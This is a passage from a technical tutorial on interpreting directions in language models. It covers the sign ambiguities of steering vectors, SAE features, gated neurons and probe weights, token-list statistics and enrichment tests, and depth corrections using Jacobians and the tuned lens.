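A difference of means also has only one orientation, even if the differences within individual pairs of examples point in different directions. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), cites earlier findings that steering vectors with a positive average effect can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Across 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun found that steering was more reliable where these differences pointed in similar directions, and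 where the positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. It therefore makes sense to check the spread of the individual differences before relying heavily on the sign of their average.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma\, a\, b^\top$, where $\sigma$ is a positive number, $b$ is the direction that the matrix reads from its input and $a$ is the direction it writes. Since $(-a)(-b)^\top = a\,b^\top$, flipping both vectors gives the same matrix, and which pair the software returns depends on the numerical routine. The dot product of $b$ with the matrix's inputs on real prompts shows which way the model uses $a$. If it is nearly always negative, the model promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list for $a$. If both signs are common, the model promotes the top of the list on some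 inputs and the bottom on others.

Principal components, the directions along which a set of states varies most, also have an arbitrary sign, because the variance along $v$ equals the variance along $-v$. If the states are labeled, one can choose the sign that gives a positive dot product with the difference of means.

The sign is easiest to read for SAE features. Their coefficients are never negative unless a researcher makes them so, so an active feature adds a positive multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream. The feature therefore promotes the tokens at the top of the list, at least relative to those at the bottom.

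Ordinary neurons come close to this. GPT-2's neurons pass a single input through a function called GELU, whose output can be as large as one likes but never falls below about −0.17, so their strong activations are all positive. Most recent open models use gated neurons, for which this is no longer true. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the consequences. A gated neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and its activation on a normalised state $x$ is a product:

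$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\; (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron's activation is the coefficient of its output vector, $w_{\text{out}}$. With a gate input of 3, the Swish factor is about 2.86. Multiplying it by the other input gives an activation of 5.7 if that input is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector on one prompt and subtract it just as strongly on another.

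Swish is also slightly below zero for negative inputs. With a gate input of −1, the factor is about −0.27, which reverses the sign again, so a second input of 2 gives an activation of about −0.54. Even values this small can matter, as Gerstner and Schütze report clear cases where treating Swish as zero for negative inputs is misleading.

They also point out that changing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of its output vector is therefore as arbitrary as that of a singular vector, and so is the sign of the output vector's alignment with any token. The cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, however, stays the same. If it is strongly positive, the neuron adds more of what it detects, and if it is strongly negative, the neuron removes some of it. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median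 of this cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

One example is a neuron whose gate responds when a verb is due. Its input and output vectors lie along the direction for "review" but point opposite ways, so the neuron lowers the residual stream's "review" component when it is positive and raises it when it is negative. "Review" will be at one end of the list of tokens ranked by alignment with the output vector, but the neuron doesn't consistently promote or suppress it.

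### Probe weights and the signal they detect

The labels determine a probe's orientation. If a researcher codes "concept present" as 1 and "concept absent" as 0, the weight vector points towards states that resemble the "concept present" examples, and swapping the codes turns $w$ into $-w$. But even when the vector is oriented correctly, its alignment with a single token can have the wrong sign.

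A classifier's weights have to pick up the signal and also cancel noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this is a problem for brain recordings, where researchers often took large classifier weights as evidence of where a signal was. In their simplest example, the first measurement is signal plus noise, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). But the signal is present only in the first measurement, so it lies along (1, 0).

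Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two coordinates of a residual-stream state, and let the probe weights be (1, −1). When the signal grows by one unit, the state moves by (1, 0), so the logit of a token with the vector (0, 1) doesn't change. But the token's dot product with the probe weights is −1, which wrongly suggests that the concept suppresses it. A token with the vector (1, 1) has a dot product of 0 with the probe weights, although the signal raises its logit.

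The scores still correctly describe the effect of adding the vector to the state. Adding (1, −1) lowers the logit of the first token, but this doesn't show what the model does when the concept is present.

In their second example, Haufe and colleagues show that a useless coordinate can have the larger weight. The two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they don't differ in the second coordinate. But the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, with this covariance within each class:

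$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second. A token along the second axis would therefore seem strongly promoted, although the concept has no effect on it. A token with the vector (2, −1.5) scores −1 with these weights but +2 with the direction (1, 0) that separates the class means, so the probe gives the wrong sign.

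The remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the states, $\Sigma_h$, which gives what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h\, w = \operatorname{Cov}(h,\; w \cdot h)$$

The second form is easier to compute. It only requires the covariance of each coordinate of the state with the probe's output, which avoids building a matrix with millions of entries. In the first example, if signal and noise are independent and the signal has variance 1, the covariances with $x_1 - x_2$ are 1 and 0, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

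For the standard linear classifier, the pattern is simply the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker derive this in a line. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the difference of the class means and $\pi$ for the share of examples labelled 1. The classifier's weights are $w = \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu$, and the total covariance is the covariance within the classes plus the part due to the gap between them, $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying the two, with $k$ for the dot product $w \cdot \Delta\mu$, gives

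$$\Sigma_h\, w = \Sigma_W\, w + \pi(1-\pi)\, k\, \Delta\mu = \bigl[1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, k\bigr]\, \Delta\mu$$

Since $\Sigma_W$ is an invertible covariance matrix, $k$ is positive. The bracket is then positive too, so the result points along $\Delta\mu$. A positive $k$ also means that the angle between $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ is less than 90 degrees. The probe's orientation is right in this sense, but for many tokens, $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ can still have alignments of opposite sign with the token's unembedding.

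Mehrafarin and Konstas compared these directions for 150 probes, which they trained on states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to tell recovering states from failed ones. The pattern and the difference of means were nearly identical, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models, but the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weights also changed more when the training questions changed. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping sets of questions. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine between the weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the pattern.

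As a rough estimate, if token vectors were spread evenly over all directions, a token's alignments with two directions whose cosine is $c$ would have the same sign with probability $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$. That is 60% for a cosine of 0.30 and 57% for 0.23, compared with 50% by chance. Real token vectors are not spread evenly, so the true figures will differ, but I see no reason to trust the sign of an individual token's alignment with weights like these.

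Mehrafarin and Konstas, like many others, standardise each coordinate before training a probe, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting weights apply to the standardised state, so one has to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing the weights with token vectors or computing a pattern from the original states.

Steering experiments also favour the difference of means over the probe direction. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a classifier-like vector to the difference of means, and compared them at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). The difference of means was not always the best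 for steering, however. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27% to 56% more strongly, though the gain shrank or vanished when the texts for steering and detection matched. They computed all their directions by formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained by gradient descent.

The sign can still mislead after weights are converted to a pattern. Swapping the labels reverses the pattern, and the pattern also includes anything correlated with the concept in the data. If the positive reviews in a dataset are also longer, the pattern will partly point towards long reviews. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of brain recordings, uses only the size of its patterns, on the grounds that labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can all affect their sign. Someone reading a token list needs the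 sign to tell promotion from suppression, so they have to keep track of the labels and check the data for such confounds.

### Adding, negating and removing a direction

People often treat subtracting a direction and removing it as the same operation. Subtracting $2v$ changes every state by the same amount. Removing $v$ takes away whatever component the state already has along it, so that the new state is

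$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\, \hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. The coefficient here is $-(\hat v \cdot h)$, which can have either sign. For a token with a score of 1 with $\hat v$, and with the normalisation scale fixed at 1, the logit changes as follows:

| State's component along $\hat v$ | Adding $2\hat v$ | Adding $-2\hat v$ | Removing $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2 | −2 | −3 |
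| 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| −3 | +2 | −2 | +3 |

In the last row, removing a direction that promotes the token raises the token's logit because the state had a negative component along that direction. Subtracting the direction would lower the logit, so removal is not simply a weaker kind of subtraction.

A state's component along the direction may also be nonzero when the concept is absent. Suppose the component averages 7 on prompts with the concept and 5 on prompts without it. Removing the direction takes the first group's average from 7 to 0, which is 3.5 times the distance between the groups. To imitate the concept's absence, one would set the component to 5 instead.

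Removing an SAE feature can mean two things. The first is subtracting the feature's own contribution, which is its coefficient times its decoder vector. Because the coefficient is never negative, this can only lower the logits of tokens with positive scores. The second is removing the state's whole component along the decoder vector, including what other features contribute to it. This changes the state even when the feature is inactive, and can move it in either direction along the vector.

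With the scale fixed, adding $-v$ instead of $v$ reverses the change in every logit, but not every change in probability. In the three-token example, A's probability fell from 0.333 to 0.245 whether one added $v$ or $-v$, because in each case another token's logit rose relative to A's. The direction $-v$ also doesn't necessarily represent the opposite concept. Subtracting a direction for French makes French words less likely relative to others, but what replaces them depends on the prompt and on which tokens are at the bottom of the direction's list.

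*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applied steering vectors with positive and negative coefficients at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Some vectors improved accuracy slightly at small positive strengths. Reversing the sign sometimes turned the gain into a loss and sometimes only removed it. Test accuracy is a very indirect measure of a single token's logit, so these results are weak evidence about a direction's alignment with the unembedding, but they are a reason to run the negative coefficient separately instead of inferring its effect from the positive one.

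## From a token list to a meaning

The ten highest-scoring tokens make up 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a label based on them can easily be too narrow, too broad or about the wrong property. It is safer to look at the scores of all the tokens first, then read both ends of the list and test a specific guess.

### The shape of the whole profile

A direction's logit-weight profile is the distribution of its scores over the whole vocabulary. Three numbers describe its shape. For centred scores $s_t$, which average zero over the $V$ tokens, they are

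$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t s_t^2, \qquad \text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{s_t}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far the direction moves the tokens' logits apart. Cubing keeps the sign of each score, so the skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the promoted side and negative when it is on the suppressed side. The fourth power weights extreme scores very heavily, so the kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Doubling the length of $v$ quadruples the variance but leaves the skewness and kurtosis unchanged, so variances are comparable only between directions of equal length.

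These numbers can pick out three shapes. A prediction profile raises a small group of tokens and leaves the others roughly where they were, and a suppression profile lowers a small group. A partition profile splits the vocabulary into two large groups and moves them apart. The table gives the values for made-up profiles that add each pattern to normal noise with a variance of 1:

| Profile | Pattern added to the noise | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
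|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | None | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Prediction | 1% of tokens raised by 5 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 6.7 |
| Suppression | 1% of tokens lowered by 5 | 1.2 | −0.87 | 6.7 |
| Partition | Half raised by 2, half lowered by 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Skewness and kurtosis barely change when a direction promotes only a very small group of tokens. If ten tokens out of 50,000 rise by 5, the skewness is 0.02 and the kurtosis is 3.1, almost the same as for noise, even though those ten would take most of the top places in the list. A direction with very low variance can still affect the output, since some neurons act through the final normalisation.

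### Early results on GPT-2

The three shapes come from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights and looked for neurons that respond to the same text in every copy. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other copies. For a baseline, they repeated the calculation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy met that threshold.

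"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" multiplies the neurons' output weights by the unembedding and compares the resulting scores with a large set of token properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. One neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a third raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers fit one of these three patterns.

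Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous at the very end. All five copies showed this pattern, as did, largely, five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models were a useful check because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its unembedding, which alone could have produced the pattern.

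Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late feed-forward layers suppress concepts as well as promote them, which refines the account by Geva and colleagues. They suggest that the model first builds up positive guesses and then sharpens or calibrates them. The depth pattern supports this, but it comes from weights alone and also fits other explanations.

A readable profile also does not show that a neuron is important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that removing universal neurons significantly increased prediction error, and that those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Prediction and suppression neurons are most common near the end of the model.

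Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the same statistics to SAE features from layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Most profiles looked roughly normal with some outliers, and the outliers on the promoted side often had a common theme. Among the rest, they described four groups:

- Features with high kurtosis and a low standard deviation promoted a few specific tokens, most noticeably closing brackets and closing quotation marks.
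- Features with high skewness and a moderate standard deviation promoted larger sets, such as digits, words in capitals or one form of verb.
- Features with a high standard deviation and low kurtosis often had two peaks, which separated tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter.
- Features with negative skewness seemed to suppress sets of tokens.

The suppressing features had low kurtosis, whereas the suppression neurons in the earlier study had high kurtosis. Bloom and Lin weren't sure a clear boundary separated these features from the partition features. They also gave no exact thresholds and did not count the features in each group. The shapes are therefore useful for describing a profile, but a label such as "suppression feature" needs the actual numbers beside it.

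### Testing whether a direction promotes a set of tokens

Bloom and Lin checked themes against the whole vocabulary with token-set enrichment analysis, which they adapted from a genetics test for whether a known set of genes is unusually active in a sample. The analysis starts with a set of tokens, such as all tokens made only of digits. It then goes down the ranked vocabulary from the top, keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it.

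In the simplest form of the test, the running sum rises by $1/n$ at each of the $n$ tokens in the set and falls by $1/(V-n)$ at every other token, so it ends at zero. The enrichment score is the sum's value where it is furthest from zero. For a set of three tokens in a vocabulary of ten, the score is 0.71 if the three are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, but only 0.33 if they are at ranks 1, 5 and 9. A set near the bottom of the ranking gets a large negative score, so the same test can detect suppression.

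The enrichment test can correct a label based on the top ten tokens. One feature's top tokens all consisted of a space and two capital letters, which suggested that the feature was for two-letter abbreviations. The test and the full profile showed that it promoted capitalised tokens of many lengths.

The feature with the highest score overall promoted verbs ending in "-ing". The software that built the verb set had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", but the feature didn't promote these, which counts against the idea that it responds only to the spelling.

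Overlapping sets are a common source of error. Another feature scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, but many English words are both, so the two results are not separate findings. Telling the sets apart would require comparing words that belong to only one, such as "began" and "begun".

Bloom and Lin did not compute significance levels or correct for the number of tests, and they say large-scale use would need such a correction. Their plots show only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, so they probably leave out most features that mainly suppress tokens. As with single cosines, the best baseline is the highest score that control directions reach on the same sets.

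### Coherent lists in larger models

The GPT-2 results cover small models, and the feature study covers a single layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not use skewness or kurtosis, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the three shapes. They asked instead whether the top of each list is coherent, and called a feature semantic if it passed three tests:

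- Its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, measured by how many letters one must change to turn one token into another.
- The vectors of its top ten tokens have high cosines with one another.
- Its scores are concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens.

The cutoff for each test was the median for the layer two thirds of the way through the model. Averaged over layers, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B passed all three tests, as did 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama. Stricter cutoffs, at the 75th percentile, lowered these shares to 10%, 10% and 7%, and looser ones, at the 25th, raised them to 50%, 51% and 33%.

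The pattern across layers was much more stable. In Llama, almost no features passed in the early layers, but over half passed in the last layer. In both Gemma models, the share that passed was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Gemma, like GPT-2, uses one matrix for both input and output tokens. An early feature that detects the word "trust" can therefore have "trust" at the top of its output list, even if later layers use the feature for something else. In such a model, a coherent list from an early layer is weaker evidence about the output than one from a late layer.

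Liu and Deng checked their classification by giving another language model only each feature's top five tokens and asking it to label whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. The labels matched the classification about 90% of the time or more. However, the sample contained only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, and borderline features would probably have been harder to label.

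They also removed individual features while the model ran. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its own top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size did. They reported only the size of the change, so the experiment supports the link between feature and token but does not test whether the feature raises or lowers the token's logit.

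### When the bottom of the list means something

Centred scores sum to zero, so any direction that gives some tokens positive scores must give others negative ones. The tokens at the bottom of the list need not be opposite in meaning to those at the top. If 500 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens have an average score of 5, the other 49,757 have an average of only −0.05. The lowest-ranked tokens may then just be those with the most negative noise.

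Bloom and Lin report that the two ends of a feature's token list are rarely both interpretable. In a typical example, the top tokens were about statistics and the bottom ones had no visible theme. One exception was a feature that had "Mr" and men's names among its promoted tokens, and whose ten lowest tokens were mostly related to women. Its skewness wasn't negative, so someone looking only at the summary statistics would not have suspected that it suppressed anything in particular.

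The bottom of the token list is more likely to be meaningful when the direction comes from a comparison. For example, a difference of means between positive and negative film reviews subtracts the average for negative reviews, so words of criticism should be near the bottom. Two peaks or a long lower tail in the profile are also reasons to look for a theme at the bottom of the list.

Readers find themes even in random lists, and someone who knows that the top tokens relate to men may be quick to conclude that the bottom ones relate to women. It is therefore better to have someone label the bottom tokens without seeing the top ones, and to compare the lowest score with the lowest scores of control directions.

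If neither check supports a theme, the evidence supports only the claim that the direction promotes the top group relative to the rest of the vocabulary. That description is usually enough for an SAE feature, because its coefficient is never negative. The bottom of the list matters much more for a steering vector that someone plans to subtract, because subtracting the vector promotes those tokens most.

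### Spelling variants and word fragments

Most vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. One of the semantic features in Gemma-2-9B has these top ten tokens, some of which begin with a space: "Ex", "ex", "ex", "EX", "Ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC", "eks" and "exc". Ignoring spaces and capitals leaves four different strings. They could be the prefix in "ex-husband" or the beginnings of words such as "exhibit" and "excellent", and the list doesn't show which.

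The spelling test's cutoffs are low, so a high score can come from variants of one word, from fragments with the same letters, or from short words that share a letter or two. For example, by the formula Liu and Deng use, "coffee", "tea" and "soda" have an average similarity of 0.19, above the cutoff of 0.16 for Gemma-2-2B.

Before counting how many tokens support a theme, one should merge those that differ only in capitals, spaces or word endings, and translate those in other languages. Another feature in Gemma-2-9B has "your" and "yours" at the top, along with Lithuanian, Thai and Korean forms of "you" and "your". A reader who knew only English might dismiss the non-English tokens as noise, but they are good evidence that the feature is about meaning and not just spelling.

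The merged variants are still worth checking, because the direction may control formatting. Common formatting is weak evidence of this, however. About 66% of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space, so ten tokens chosen independently at random would all begin with one about 1.6% of the time, which amounts to hundreds of lists in a dictionary of 20,000 features. Only 5.5% of the tokens are all capitals, so a top ten made up entirely of them would be very unlikely by chance.

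Fragments are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on the token before them. The "oregressive" in the logit lens example makes sense only after "aut". To guess a fragment's meaning, one can run a dictionary through the tokenizer and look for a common theme among the words that contain the fragment. The guess still needs to be checked on real text. Bloom and Lin found a feature that promotes girls' names and is especially active on the "ole" of "Carole", which GPT-2 splits into "Car" and "ole". The token "ole" alone did not activate it.

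### Testing a contrast chosen in advance

A label invented after reading the token list will naturally fit it. A contrast is a stricter test because one chooses the tokens and the expected sign before looking at any scores. For example, to test whether a direction favours agreement, one could compare the scores for "yes" and "no".

The ranking alone can be misleading about how much a direction changes the odds between two tokens. Suppose one direction has scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 1.9 for "no". Both tokens may be near the top, but with $\rho = 1$ the direction multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Another direction has scores of −0.5 for "yes" and −2.5 for "no". Neither token would be near the top, yet it multiplies the same odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

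It is better to use several matched pairs than one, such as "yes" and "no", "Yes" and "No", and both again with a leading space. With $m$ pairs, the average contrast vector and its standardised score are

$$c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_{\text{yes},i} - w_{\text{no},i}\right), \qquad z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{v \cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Subtracting within each pair cancels much of what the two words share, such as being capitalized and being short answers. For a direction drawn uniformly at random, $z$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Control directions built like the real one give a more realistic baseline, for the same reasons as with single cosines.

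If $z$ is large and positive, the direction favours "yes" over "no", but that alone doesn't show it is an agreement direction. An agreement direction should also have a positive $z$ for related contrasts, such as "agree" against "disagree" and "correct" against "wrong", and little effect on an unrelated one, such as "tea" against "coffee". The number of contrasts tried also matters, because a random direction has $|z| > 2.6$ in about one contrast in 100. A value of that size is weak evidence if it is the largest of 100 tried.

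Contrasts also work for whole sets of tokens. Bloom and Lin compared each feature's enrichment for the 300 most common boys' names with its enrichment for the 300 most common girls' names. Features with high scores for both seem to promote names in general. Only a large difference between the two scores suggests that a feature distinguishes boys' names from girls' names.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

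A common way to label a feature is to describe what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. The resulting label can differ from what the token list suggests, and both can be right. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Together, the two findings suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

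In an SAE, the encoder vector determines when a feature is active, and a separate decoder vector is what the feature adds to the state. Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two in Gemma-2-9B, with lower values in the early layers and much lower values throughout Llama-3.1-8B. The token list comes from the decoder vector, so it describes only what the feature adds to the state.

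Because a language model predicts the next token, what is useful for a feature to detect is often different from what is useful for it to promote. For example, a feature can detect that a bracket is open and promote the closing bracket.

For suppression neurons, the token list and the activating texts can seem to contradict each other. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is often active just before a year, so someone who saw only the activating texts might mistake it for a neuron that predicts years. The researchers suggest that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several imperfect neurons for and against a year combine into a better estimate.

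Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from both sides for about 12,000 features and neurons in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 models. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- the texts that activated the feature most strongly;
- the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its alignment with the unembedding;
- the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts.

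The token changes include the response of later layers, while the alignment covers only the direct effect.

Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model wrote text with the feature amplified and, separately, with each of two random features amplified. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

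Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and both kinds of output-based description did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, with the widest at 15 to 30 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since each test measures what one kind of evidence directly describes, but it shows that a good description of when a feature is active can be a poor one of what the feature causes. Combining all three kinds of evidence did better than any single kind on both tests, except where a more elaborate method had optimised the activation-based descriptions for the input side.

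The token list can also help find texts that activate a feature. In Gemma-2 SAEs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to find inputs for features that had seemed "dead", meaning that no known text activated them. Output-based and input-based descriptions also sometimes scored similarly on the input test, so a token list can provide a quick first guess at what activates a feature.

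A careful description of a feature therefore has two parts, such as "active on text about business competition; raises the logits of words for war". A trained steering vector has no encoder and no activating texts, because the person using it decides when to add it. Its description has to come from its effect on the output, and should name the tokens it promotes, the tokens it promotes them relative to, and the sign of the coefficient.

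## Directions taken from earlier layers

Steering vectors usually come from a model's middle layers, where a vector's total effect on the output can differ from the direct effect measured by its alignment with the unembedding. The earlier a direction enters the residual stream, the more blocks respond to it before the output.

### How later layers change a direction's effect

Let $h_\ell$ be the state after layer $\ell$ and $h_L$ the final state at the same position. Adding a small vector $v$ to $h_\ell$ changes $h_L$ by approximately $Jv$. Here $J = \partial h_L / \partial h_\ell$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. With the normalisation scale fixed at 1 and the gain folded into the token vector $w_t$, the logit of token $t$ changes by

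$$\Delta_t \approx w_t \cdot Jv = (J^\top w_t) \cdot v$$

The second form shows that correcting for depth means replacing each token's vector $w_t$ with $J^\top w_t$ before taking the dot product.

Since every layer adds to the state, its own Jacobian has the form $I + A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ describes the layer's response. If two layers remain, the total is

$$J = (I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

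The identity term gives the direct effect, $w_t \cdot v$. The next two terms give each layer's response to $v$, and the last term gives the second layer's response to what the first one added. The number of terms doubles with every layer, so with 20 layers left, the direct effect is one term among about a million. Most of the others may be tiny, but their sum need not be. After the last layer, $J = I$, and the alignment differs from the true effect only because of the normalisation.

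The responses can reverse the sign of the reading. Suppose that $v$ and a token's vector $u_t$ are both (1, 0), that the gain is 1, and that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direct reading is $u_t \cdot v = +1$, with a cosine of 1. But $Jv = (-0.5, 0)$, so adding the direction lowers the logit by 0.5. The later layers respond to one unit along the first coordinate by writing −1.5 units along it. Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons with this kind of effect, which remove part of what they detect, are typical of the last layers.

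A direction can also have a large effect that its alignment doesn't show at all. The direction (0, 1) has an alignment of 0 with the same token, but it raises that token's logit by 2 if a later layer adds twice the second coordinate to the first.

Oskin measured how much of an added vector's direction remains at the output of a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Vectors added before the second layer kept about a tenth of their direction, and those added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Vectors added at the final layer, however, kept less than those added just before it.

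The Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes, but people often add steering vectors about as long as the state. Suppose a later neuron does nothing until a coordinate exceeds 3, and then subtracts 1.5 times the excess. If the coordinate starts at 1, the derivative is 1, which predicts that adding 10 will raise the final value by 10. Instead, the coordinate reaches 11, the neuron subtracts 12, and the final value is −1, which is 2 lower than before.

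$J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, because attention patterns and neuron activations depend on the input. For a single prompt, automatic differentiation can compute $Jv$ without building the matrix, using roughly as much compute as another run or two of the model. This gives the most faithful first-order reading, but the reading depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

The term "Jacobian" can also refer to a different matrix. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a matrix for one input that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, by treating the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the gating part of each neuron as constants during differentiation. This matrix decomposes the output for that input, but it does not show how the output would respond to an added vector. For example, if a model computes $x^2$ as $x$ times a gate equal to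 $x$, then holding the gate constant at $x = 3$ gives a slope of 3, and 3 × 3 gives the output of 9 exactly. The true derivative is 6, so raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.6.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a trained correction for depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, kept the model's weights frozen and learned a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer. They applied these before the usual output step:

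$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix of unembedding vectors. The training loss was the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Each matrix started as the identity, so that training began from the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, mostly on text held out from the model's own training.

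The offset corrects for the average vector that later layers add, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix corrects for changes in how the model represents the same information at different depths. Together they gave much better predictions than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters. They also reduced the logit lens's systematic bias towards some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias made the lens's average prediction differ from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

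Adding $v$ to the state $h_\ell$ changes $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ by $A_\ell v$, so the corrected score for token $t$ is $w_t \cdot A_\ell v$. The offset $b_\ell$ cancels and should be left out when reading a direction, because including it would add the same token scores to every reading.

Without its offset, the tuned lens loses much of its advantage over the logit lens in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token had a cosine of about 0.9, and the two lenses gave almost identical predictions once the offset was removed. The tuned lens's advantage at those depths therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every input. If other models behave the same way,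 a tuned-lens reading of an early-layer direction will be close to the logit-lens reading, even though early layers most need a correction.

The matrix contributes more in later layers, but it reflects correlation and not necessarily cause. Suppose that two coordinates of the state are always equal in real text, and that later layers double the first and ignore the second. A map with weights (2, 0) or (1, 1) would predict the result perfectly, but a penalty on large weights, such as the small one Belrose and colleagues used, favours (1, 1). The direction (0, 1) would then get a score of 1, although adding it has no effect. The risk of such errors is greatest for directions unlike anything in the training text, which can include trained steering vectors.

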